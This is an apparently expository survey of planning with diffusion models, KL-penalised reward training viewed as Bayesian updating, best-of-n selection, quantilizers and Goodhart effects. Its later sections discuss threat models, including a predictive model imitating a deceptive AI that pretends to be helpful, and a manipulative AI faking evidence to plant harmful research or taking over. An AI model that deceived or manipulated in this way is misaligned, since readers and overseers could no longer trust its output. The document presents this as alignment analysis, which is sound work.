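This is classifier-free guidance. Setting ω to 1 gives ordinary conditioning on the return, and larger values exaggerate whatever distinguishes high-return trajectories from the rest. Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the running tasks.

The same formula can combine conditions by adding up their differences. Ajay and colleagues trained the model on demonstrations that each satisfied one rule about which block should be higher than another. In 64 per cent of attempts, the model then satisfied combinations of rules that no demonstration had covered. But leaving out the actions does not remove the optimism, because the model can still generate a sequence of states in which the gamble pays off, and the inverse dynamics model will then output the action of gambling. Ajay and colleagues note that their main reinforcement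 learning tests had deterministic or nearly deterministic dynamics.

### Guidance or selection

A simpler method is to generate several plans without guidance and keep the best. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and evaluated over 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter. Their best overall design usually generates 50 plans consisting only of states. A separate critic network predicts each plan's return, and an inverse dynamics model infers the first action of the plan with the highest predicted return.

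Selection beat both kinds of guidance in the maze tasks, including mazes where the planner controls a four-legged simulated ant. Classifier-free guidance was slightly better in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm must complete several jobs in a row. Lu, Han and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the data contain many near-optimal episodes, which is true of the maze recordings but not the kitchen ones.

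Their later tests with a simulated hand fit this explanation. The hand opens doors, hammers nails, turns a pen and moves a ball. For each task, one dataset came from an expert policy and another mixed human demonstrations with the output of an imitator. Averaging the published scores separately for the two kinds of data gives:

| Method | Expert data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no guidance | 106 | 16 |
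| Reward gradient | 107 | 17 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 112 | 24 |
| Selection | 115 | 24 |

With expert data, one unguided plan already does well because it imitates an expert. Selection improves on this by picking out the better plans. With mixed data, selection no longer outperforms classifier-free guidance. Selection depends on the data because it can only choose among the plans the model generates. If the model generates a good plan once in ten attempts, 50 attempts will almost certainly include one. If it does so once in a thousand, the chance is only about 5 per cent. Guidance can move a sample towards plans that the model would rarely generate on its own.

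These results separate prediction from planning more clearly than Diffuser did. The diffusion model predicts what the recorded agents might do, the critic predicts how well each course of action would turn out, and a single line of code picks the one with the highest score. Planning requires all three. The recorded agents also did some of the planning, especially when they were experts.

Selecting the highest-scoring episode can also reward luck. Suppose a model generates 50 episodes of the safe/risky problem, choosing actions by coin toss, and a critic scores each episode by its return. At least one episode will almost certainly contain a winning gamble, so the planner will gamble nearly every time and lose 2 on average. If the critic instead scored only the first action, by its average return, the planner would choose the safe one.

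*Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Huang, Balim and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The program steers a batch of plans with a reward gradient, moves each plan back within the robot's physical limits after every denoising step, and picks the highest-scoring one. To run at 50 actions per second, it plans only 11 steps ahead and starts computing the next plan while the robot still has three actions left.

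### Searching over unfinished plans

A gradient can only improve a plan by small changes, which may lead to a poor plan. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) gives the example of a robot that must collect gold on its way through a maze. If the gold is off the shortest route, the guidance has to be strong enough to pull the path towards the gold without pulling it through a wall, and the right strength depends on where the gold is. The planner first generates a varied set of plans by pushing the samples away from one another. It then branches from these plans and uses the reward gradient to refine each branch.

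Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, bring back the explicit search that Diffuser was meant to replace with sampling. Monte Carlo tree search, widely used in game-playing programs, builds a tree of possible moves and spends most of its time on the promising branches. A tree with one level per step would be far too deep for a 500-step plan, so Yoon and colleagues divide the plan into about five sections and make each section a node.

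The search repeats four operations. The program first picks an unfinished plan, favouring those with high average scores but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It then generates the next section at one of five guidance strengths, from zero to strong. To estimate the outcome, it roughly fills in the rest of the plan, skipping most of the denoising steps. Finally, it scores the completed plan and adds the score to the record of every earlier section on that branch.

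Sections sampled with zero guidance resemble ordinary behaviour in the recordings, which is useful for exploring, while strong guidance produces sections that head for the goal. The search can therefore plan a route that goes around an obstacle in one section and straight for the goal in the next, whereas Diffuser uses the same guidance strength for the whole plan.

Yoon and colleagues tested the method in very large mazes, with either a simple moving point or the simulated ant:

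| Method | Success, point | Success, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, one plan | 0% | 0% |
| Diffuser, regular replanning | 0% | 0% |
| Diffuser, best of many plans | 4% | 4% |
| Diffusion Forcing | 50% | 24% |
| Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion | 100% | 94% |

Diffusion Forcing denoises the early parts of a plan before the later ones but does not search. The best-of-many method used about as many denoising steps as the tree search, so extra computation alone does not explain the difference. Selection worked well for Lu, Han and colleagues because good plans were common among their samples. In a very large maze, a complete plan is rarely right from beginning to end, so building and checking it one section at a time takes fewer attempts.

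But a section that looks good may still lead to a dead end. Yoon and colleagues tried a greedy version that kept the best-looking section each time and never went back. It failed in every very large maze, even with 20 candidates per section. The full tree search succeeded only 18 per cent of the time when it did not denoise early sections first. It also needed a range of guidance strengths. Its success rate in the very large point maze fell to 54 per cent when all five were weak and to 74 per cent when all were strong.

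The search is slow. In a smaller maze, splitting the plan into five sections gave 100 per cent success but took 65 seconds, compared with 80 per cent in 11 seconds when the plan was treated as one section. The method also performed poorly when a robot arm had to move several cubes. With two cubes, it succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts, or 50 per cent with regular replanning. Replacing the policy that carried out the plans with one trained only on single cubes raised the success rate to 78 per cent, so many of the remaining failures came from carrying out the plan.

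### The plan that gets executed

A planner can also generate a good plan and then choose a different one. Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ExecDiffuser*, measure this problem in simulated driving. Their planner generates up to eight possible paths for a car and commits to one. To find out what it missed, they copy the simulator's state, drive every path for eight seconds, and compare the results:

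sample-to-execution gap = average of (score of best path − score of chosen path)

They first improved the generator without changing the selector, which had learned from recorded human driving. The average score of the best available path rose from 90.33 to 91.36, but the score of the chosen path fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The gap between the two grew from 0.51 to 1.72. The chosen path's score fell only slightly, but it fell in all five training runs.

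Pei and colleagues then kept their final generator fixed and changed the selector:

| Selector | Chose the best path | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from human driving | 56.4% | 2.50 |
| Fixed formula for safety, progress and comfort | 68.9% | 1.82 |
| New learned selector | 86.6% | 0.62 |

The new selector's inputs include the surrounding traffic and the path chosen in the previous planning cycle. Its choices still affect the score after the car replans. In another test, the car followed a path chosen by either the old or the new selector for the first four seconds of an eight-second window, and then the same complete planner took over. Cars that started on the new selector's path scored 1.90 points higher.

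This selector still relies on predictions of what other road users will do. Before it ranks the paths, a safety check removes those that would leave the road or soon cause a collision. The check's false-acceptance rate was 2.7 per cent overall and 5.1 per cent at junctions with a blocked view.

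## Language models: reward training as Bayesian updating, and selection measured in bits

A language model can write several answers and pass them to a separate scorer, much as the driving planner scores several paths. Developers usually also build people's preferences into the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. The training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that this penalty makes the ideal result of the training a Bayesian posterior.

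### Reward as evidence

Write π₀(x) for the probability that the original model gives to a complete text x, r(x) for the reward, and π for the model after training. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average is over texts from π, and β is the price of each nat of departure from the original. Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

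−β E[log(π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)))]

Let Z be the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all texts. The step that Todorov used for a single transition then turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z doesn't depend on π, so the best model is π* itself.

The formula for π* is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Raising a text's reward by β multiplies its odds by about 2.72, so the reward counts as stronger evidence when β is small. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reader finds the text inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is the original model conditioned on the reader finding the text inoffensive.

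Levine had to hold the dynamics fixed because the posterior would otherwise overstate the chance of lucky outcomes. A language model writing an answer doesn't have this problem because it chooses every token, so it could follow the exact posterior. This is no longer true if the text includes user replies or web search results, which the model cannot choose.

To see the effect of β, take a model with three possible answers, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2:

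| β | P(reward 0) | P(reward 1) | P(reward 2) | Average reward | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.59 |

As β approaches 0, all the probability moves to the best answer, and the divergence approaches log 100, or 4.61 nats. If several answers tied for best, they would keep their original proportions, so the limit is the original model conditioned on getting the highest reward.

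Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a model that only maximises reward puts no probability on the second-best text. They cite less fluent and more repetitive output in translation, summarisation and story generation as signs of it.

They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward without the penalty makes the model collapse, while a method that fits a target distribution without reinforcement learning does about as well as RLHF. This is a good argument for the penalty, but the two descriptions share the same optimum, so choosing between them doesn't change the ideal model. The Bayesian description helps separate two kinds of failure. The target may be wrong because the reward misses something people care about, or the trained network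 may approximate the target poorly.

Korbak and colleagues also admitted that their account did not explain a regularity in RLHF experiments, where the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, supplies much of the explanation. If the rewards of the original model's texts have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

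gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2 KL)

whatever the training method. With exactly Gaussian rewards, the posterior reaches this limit. Multiplying by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β, at a divergence of σ²/2β². Doubling the gain therefore costs four times the divergence.

### Sharpening a model without a reward

If reward training only reweights what the original model can already produce, better sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling from a sharpened distribution, in which each text's probability is proportional to p(x)^α. They used α = 4, so a text twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable.

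The sharpened distribution is also a case of π*. Since p^α = p × exp((α − 1) log p), it is the posterior for a β of 1/(α − 1) and a reward of log p(x), the log-probability the model assigns to a complete answer x.

Sharpening whole texts differs from the usual low-temperature sampling, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a model starts with token a 45 per cent of the time and then has only one way to continue. It starts with b 55 per cent of the time and then has two equally likely continuations. With an exponent of 4, low-temperature sampling gives a and b weights of 0.45⁴ and 0.55⁴, so it picks a with probability 0.31. Sharpening whole texts gives them weights of 0.45⁴ and 2 × 0.275⁴, so it picks a with probability 0.78. To weight the first token correctly, the sampler has to add up everything that could follow it, as the backward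 messages do in Levine's model.

That sum is too large to compute for real text, so Karan and Du used a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm to sample approximately from the sharpened distribution. The algorithm cuts a draft at a random point, has the model rewrite everything after the cut, and accepts or rejects the new draft by comparing the two drafts' probabilities under that distribution, with a correction for how likely the model is to propose each one. On mathematics problems, the algorithm generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

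The comparison was with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained only on mathematics problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened texts | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
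| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Sharpening came close to GRPO in mathematics without training the model or checking its answers. However, low temperature alone produced 19 of the 25 points gained in the first row. Sharpening's large wins over GRPO with Phi-3.5-mini are also less impressive because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

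Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on harder problems. On a standard mathematics test, sharpening raised the score of a small Qwen3 model from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4 per cent. The gain from sharpening was smaller partly because their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature. On competition problems from 2024 and 2025, sharpening scored 9.6 and 13.8 per cent, no better overall than always taking the most probable next token, which scored 16.7 and 13.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning scored about 23 per cent in both years.

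Sharpening may have failed on the hard problems because confidence is a poor guide to correctness there, or because the sampler never got close to the sharpened distribution. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent, which suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right, since a model can assign high probability to the continuation of a repetitive text.

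Zhang and colleagues also found that the reinforcement-learned model differed from the original in only a few important places. They let the original model write each answer, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models ranked different next tokens highest. This happened at about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Making the original model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35 per cent of the improvement alone. The mixed system also kept more variety. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 67.5 per cent of them at least once, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model.

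Other researchers have reduced the computation sharpening requires. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends several partial answers at once and duplicates the promising ones, while *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is uncertain.

### Counting bits

A KL divergence also measures how strongly a procedure selects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a related measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in preference as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the measure is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome counts as 19.9 bits.

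*How to measure optimisation power* objects that the definition does not specify what counts as a random try. Typing letters at random would almost never produce a readable page, but a language model produces one routinely. For a model that has undergone reward training, a natural baseline is the model before that training, although the number of bits then does not measure how capable the original model was.

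With the original model as the standard, the two measures are closely related. As in the safe/risky problem, conditioning on an event of probability p gives a divergence of exactly log(1/p). Any other distribution π that guarantees the event costs more:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = log(1/p) + KL(π ‖ π₀ given the event)

Conditioning a model on an event makes that event certain with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model. Restricting a model to the top sixteenth of its answers gives a divergence of log 16, which is 2.77 nats or 4 bits.

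Yudkowsky's count applies to a single outcome, while the divergence applies to the procedure that produced it. An ordinary sample will occasionally score 20 bits by luck, even though the divergence for ordinary sampling is zero.

### The cost of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. To calculate its divergence, replace each answer's reward with its rank u, the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

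log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of log u under that density is −1/n. For n = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. That is less than the cost of conditioning on the top sixteenth because best-of-16 doesn't guarantee such an answer. All sixteen draws miss the top sixteenth about 36 per cent of the time.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original model. Suppose a model says "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" has the higher reward. Selection can at most make "yes" certain, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

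The error comes from drawing the same answer more than once. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For sixteen draws and a δ of one in 100,000, the error is below 0.005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for varied essays but can be badly wrong for short factual answers or any question the model nearly always answers the same way. Since researchers judge methods by the reward they gain per nat, overstating the divergence makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

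Best-of-n and KL-penalised training usually produce different distributions. Best-of-n looks only at the order of the rewards, so it makes no difference whether the winner is slightly better or a thousand times better. The factor exp(r/β) depends on the size of the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find the exact condition under which the two agree for a single output when the rewards have no ties:

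r/β = (n − 1) log u + constant

The two factors are then the same function of rank. This condition requires a continuous range of outputs, so real language models can satisfy it only approximately.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that the difference per token shrinks to zero as texts get longer, even when each token depends on earlier ones, provided that the reward is a sum of local scores. But the number of samples must grow exponentially with length. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token text needs about 22,000 samples, and a 1,000-token text needs about 10⁴³. The two methods therefore resemble each other in theory, but nobody could draw enough samples to reproduce such training with best-of-n on long texts.

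### Limiting how hard a system selects

A system that selects very strongly may find an action that scores well because the score leaves something out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI whose task is to make money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. This announcement introduced Jessica Taylor's proposal for a more cautious design called a quantilizer.

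A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions of human traders. It ranks them by a utility function, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from these in their original proportions. No action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before, so

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

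This holds for any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the traders' plans would crash the market and cost £1 billion, so the average cost is £10,000 per plan. With q = 0.01, the worst case is that all the dangerous plans are in the most profitable 1 per cent. The quantilizer then picks a dangerous plan with probability 1 in 1,000, for an average cost of £1 million. If the single most profitable plan is dangerous, a maximiser always picks it, at a cost of £1 billion.

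Best-of-n sampling makes no plan more than n times as probable as it is in a single draw, because it can return a plan only if one of the n draws produced it. Choosing the best of 100 plans therefore has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, proposes building a quantilizer by prompting a language model to write as a good person would and then picking the best of many samples. The post expresses doubt that this is worth much. A smaller q makes the system more capable but weakens the guarantee and requires more samples. A smaller q also raises the chance of finding something other than a capable human's plan, such as the output of a deceptive AI that the model is imitating. One commenter replies that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a maximiser, not safer than the model it samples from.

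Another commenter points out that the guarantee depends on a limit to the hidden cost. Strictly, the cost only needs a finite average under the base distribution, but nobody can estimate that average from samples if very rare plans can do almost unlimited damage. The guarantee also requires that costs are never negative. Otherwise, the hidden benefits of some plans could offset the hidden harms of others, making the base distribution look harmless on average, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful plans and discard the beneficial ones.

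The ceiling applies to each choice separately, so if a system quantilizes ten successive choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as probable.

### When a small departure buys only errors

A KL penalty looks like a similar safeguard, but it limits an average over all texts, not how much more likely any one text can become. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how much this can matter. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the measured reward as

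U = V + X

where V is the true value of a text and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a Gaussian, the chance of an error above t eventually falls at least exponentially as t increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

They prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average measured reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from that model. When the heavy tail comes from the errors, such a policy's true value can be no higher than the original model's.

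Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t², for t above 1, and that errors are independent of true value. A policy can leave most of its behaviour alone and produce texts with enormous errors slightly more often:

| Errors above | Probability before | Probability after | KL, in nats | Rise in average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 5 in a thousand | 0.038 | about 10 |
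| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 5 in a million | 0.00007 | about 10 |

The average true value does not change in either row. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, Mroueh's bound would allow a rise of at most 0.27 for 0.038 nats, and a rise of 10 would require at least 50 nats.

In the first row, the policy makes the extreme texts 5,000 times as probable. A quantilizer with the same divergence of 0.038 nats could increase the probability of any text by at most 4 per cent.

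The formula for π* also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, because Z is infinite for every β. There is then no posterior, and the objective has no maximum. A language model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so their rewards are bounded, but the problem remains if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

Conditioning on a high measured reward U has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of texts with U above a threshold eventually falls back to the original average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high U most likely comes from a huge error. If the errors and true values are instead Gaussian with equal variance, about half of any excess in U comes from true value, and the average true value keeps rising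 with the threshold.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. The rewards of ordinary sampled text looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored too highly, and found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But this sequence was so improbable that a policy using it only 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the penalty would work as intended for that reward model.

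The theorem proves that such bad policies exist, not that training will find them. A reward with an upper limit also rules out the extreme version. However, the reassuring result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice.

Even light-tailed errors cause problems under strong selection. Gao and colleagues (2023) found in experiments that as a model moves further from the original, the predicted reward keeps rising while a better measure of quality starts to fall. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a remedy called soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scaled rewards, instead of always picking the answer with the highest reward. In both theory and experiments, this reduced the damage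 from over-optimisation, especially when the reward model was poor.

### Whether conditional sampling is a kind of search

These results are relevant to a dispute among AI alignment researchers on an online forum. One participant objected to treating sampling from a conditioned model as effectively the same as searching for the input with the highest score, because the two are different code and produce very different outputs. Another replied that conditioning is a search for the highest score with a penalty for departing from the model, and gave the same derivation that leads to π*.

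Conditioning solves a maximisation problem whose solution is a whole distribution over texts. The sampler then draws one text from that distribution, and that text need not maximise anything.

A third participant offered an apparent counterexample. Suppose someone wants a 600-token essay praising a company. One method samples five essays and keeps the most positive. The other searches all possible texts for the one that best combines positive sentiment with probability under the model. He expected the first method to produce a reasonable essay and the second to repeat the word "good" for 600 tokens.

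Suppose the repetitive essay has a probability of one in a billion and a sentiment score of 1. Nearly all the remaining probability is spread over a million billion ordinary essays, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and a score of 0.8. The repetitive essay is a million times as probable as any particular ordinary one and has a higher score, so the search returns it however the two are weighted. But the model almost never writes it, and even the posterior with β = 0.1 gives it a probability of only about seven in a billion.

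This doesn't refute the derivation, because the search leaves out part of the objective. Written in full, the objective is

E[r(x) + β log π₀(x)] + β H(π)

where H is entropy. The search maximises the expression inside the square brackets for one text at a time. The entropy term rewards spreading probability over many texts, and without it the vast number of ordinary essays counts for nothing. In the terms that Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku use, the search is MAP inference on π*, whereas the sampler draws from the entire posterior.

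Learning which answer is best and learning the whole distribution π* can also differ in how much data they need. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) compares the two. If the best answer is always ahead of the rest by a clear margin, cutting the expected error in the first task tenfold takes only a fixed number of extra human comparisons. The known guarantee for learning the whole distribution requires ten times as many comparisons in total for the same improvement.

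But stronger selection makes sampling more like search. In the essay example, picking the best of five essays yields the repetitive one about five times in a billion. Picking the best of ten billion almost certainly yields it, because the samples will include about ten copies. Similarly, the posterior gives the repetitive essay a 50% chance only when β falls to about 0.01. Picking from five samples applies at most 2.3 bits of selection, whereas making the repetitive essay certain takes 30 bits.

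## Asking a predictive model for an unlikely good future

Best-of-n sampling needs a scorer that can recognise a good answer, and there may not be one for a research paper on an unsolved problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses another way to get such a paper from a strong predictor. The user gives the model evidence that capable researchers have solved the problem, and the model predicts what they wrote. The main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

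The proposal relies on a difference between predicting and maximising. A machine that maximised the number of paperclips might use up everything within reach to make them. According to *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier forum post, a predictor asked for a lot of paperclips would describe someone buying them from a shop, because that is a likely way to get them. The danger arises when there is no likely way for the desired outcome to come about.

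### Prompts and fine-tuning as conditions

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model's training data to the output of a camera, which records some parts of the world and misses others. A user can condition the model only on things that such a camera could record. For example, the user can condition on a journal article that claims to solve the problem, but not on the solution being correct.

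The simplest way to condition a model is to prompt it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) describes how a user might ask for research from a world in which countries cooperate on alignment. The user writes fake press statements, news articles and research papers about the agreement, adds the title "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", and lets the model continue. To continue the text well, the model has to infer what the researchers would have discovered in those ten years.

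Small changes to a prompt can change what kind of document the model predicts. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the same heading as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report with a supposed solution. The new heading made a supposed solution more likely, but that doesn't mean it made a correct one more likely.

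If the evidence is too long for a prompt, the user can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on those documents. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally produces a posterior, so it can impose conditions that are easier to describe than to write out, such as "a paper that these reviewers would approve". However, several conditions may fit the same reward. A model rewarded for being helpful might predict a helpful AI, or one that pretends to be helpful.

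### How an unlikely condition points to manipulation

Suppose a model has to guess who played an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the most likely answer was a pair of great human players, but by 2022 it was a computer. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model could similarly infer that a brilliant research paper was written by an AI, possibly a hostile one.

A hostile AI in the predicted world would have a motive to write such a paper. If it knew that people elsewhere use predictive models to obtain research, it could make its world match their request and put something harmful in the text. Even if no such AI exists, the model may treat one as a possible explanation for the evidence, and its prediction of what that AI would write could still mislead the reader.

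Lucassen and Hubinger calculate the risk for a worst case. They assume that a manipulative AI would foresee the condition and make it true with probability 1, and that reading its output would be disastrous. They also set aside the possibility that the model takes the effects of its own predictions into account. Let x be the probability that the condition comes true without a manipulative AI. Bayes' rule then gives

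odds of manipulation afterwards = odds beforehand × 1/x

If the odds beforehand are 1 to 10,000 and the condition has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the odds afterwards are 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9 per cent. Other conditions give:

| Probability of the condition without manipulation | Probability of manipulation, given the condition |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
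| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

A manipulative AI might also emerge during the predicted period, so asking for a thousand years of research is riskier than asking for ten. Hubinger and colleagues consider adding events that would slow AI development, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories or a nuclear war that enough researchers survive. These events reduce the risk from AI that someone might build later, but they can't rule out an AI that already exists and is faking the evidence. They also make the whole condition less probable. If the war has a 1-in-50 chance of happening and doesn't affect the chance of a good paper, adding it to the 1-in-1,000 condition raises the risk from an existing AI from 9 to 83 per cent.

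Splitting the work into several requests can increase the risk of manipulation. If each of ten independent predictions has a 9 per cent chance of being manipulative, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one is. The total risk is lower if the predictions tend to be safe or manipulative together. Pasting the results of one prediction into the prompt for the next is also a problem, because it makes a year's research seem to appear overnight, which is even less likely than the original condition.

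### Predicting a plan or carrying it out

Lucassen and Hubinger derive a limit from this calculation. A condition is never worth using if its probability is below

odds of a manipulative AI × odds that the best alternative succeeds

Below this limit, the risk of manipulation alone exceeds the alternative's risk of failure. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and an alternative that works half the time, the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the alternative works nine times in ten, its odds of success are 9 to 1, and the limit rises to about 1 in 1,100. Lucassen and Hubinger advise staying well above the limit, because going near it would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

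They also ask when it is better to predict a plan's results than to carry the plan out. Let n be the probability that an ordinary prediction, with no added condition, comes from a world without a manipulative AI. Let c be the probability that the plan would succeed in such a world. If the user conditions on success, the chance of a genuine result is

nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Carrying out the plan succeeds with probability c, so prediction has the better chance when c is less than 2 − 1/n. If n is 0.9, prediction is better for any plan with less than an 89 per cent chance of success. If n is 0.5 or lower, carrying out the plan is always better.

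With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a plan that would work once in 1,000 attempts gives a genuine result 91 per cent of the time when the user predicts it. In the safe/risky problem, conditioning on a win was bad advice because the decision-maker could not re-create the luck. Here the user doesn't need to, because if the predicted researchers got lucky and wrote down a solution, the user can copy it. This works only for results that can be written down. A treaty signed in the predicted world has no force in the real one, although a description of how the negotiators reached it might be useful.

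Carrying out some steps of a plan and predicting the rest can be worse than predicting them all. Lucassen and Hubinger consider a plan with an easy step that works 90 per cent of the time and a hard step that works 10 per cent of the time. If n is 0.99, carrying out both steps succeeds 9 per cent of the time, carrying out the easy step and predicting the hard one succeeds 82 per cent of the time, and predicting both together succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Predicting both does better because a real attempt at the easy step can fail, while adding that step's success to the condition makes the condition only slightly less probable.

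These figures assume the model is capable of writing the solution, since conditioning on a brilliant paper does not give a weak model the ability to produce one.

### Improbability and explanation

In a forum discussion of the proposal, one alignment researcher argued that predicting human researchers works mainly when humanity is close to solving the problem. A weak model cannot predict what researchers will discover by 2050, while a strong one may predict that an AI will have taken over by then and will be writing under the researchers' names. If the model assigns a 1-in-32 chance to humanity avoiding this, asking for a safe future takes 5 bits of selection. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about 20 bits, and the most likely safe futures may involve an asteroid strike or a nuclear war that leaves nobody to do the research. The researcher also treated the number of bits as a measure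 of how far the model must go beyond its training data.

Another participant replied with a weather example. Suppose the prompt lists rain or sunshine for each of thirty days, and both are equally likely each day. Any particular list has a probability of about one in a billion, but a model can easily continue from it without inventing anything. If we put one in a billion into Lucassen and Hubinger's formula, with prior odds of 1 to 10,000, manipulation becomes almost certain, which can't be right for an arbitrary list of weather reports.

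The mistake is to assume that a manipulative AI would produce that particular list with probability 1. Without this assumption, the odds of manipulation change by a factor of

P(condition | manipulative AI) / P(condition | no manipulative AI)

If the AI doesn't affect the weather, the two probabilities are equal and the odds stay the same. Improbability sets only the upper limit of this factor, 1/x.

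The participant who gave the weather example also pointed out how intelligent agents complicate it. If someone tosses ten coins, the probability that they all land heads is 1 in 1,024, the same as for any other exact sequence. But people who arrange coins are much more likely to choose all heads than an irregular mixture. If one person in a hundred arranges the coins, always as heads, and everyone else tosses them, a row of ten heads is 91 per cent likely to be deliberate.

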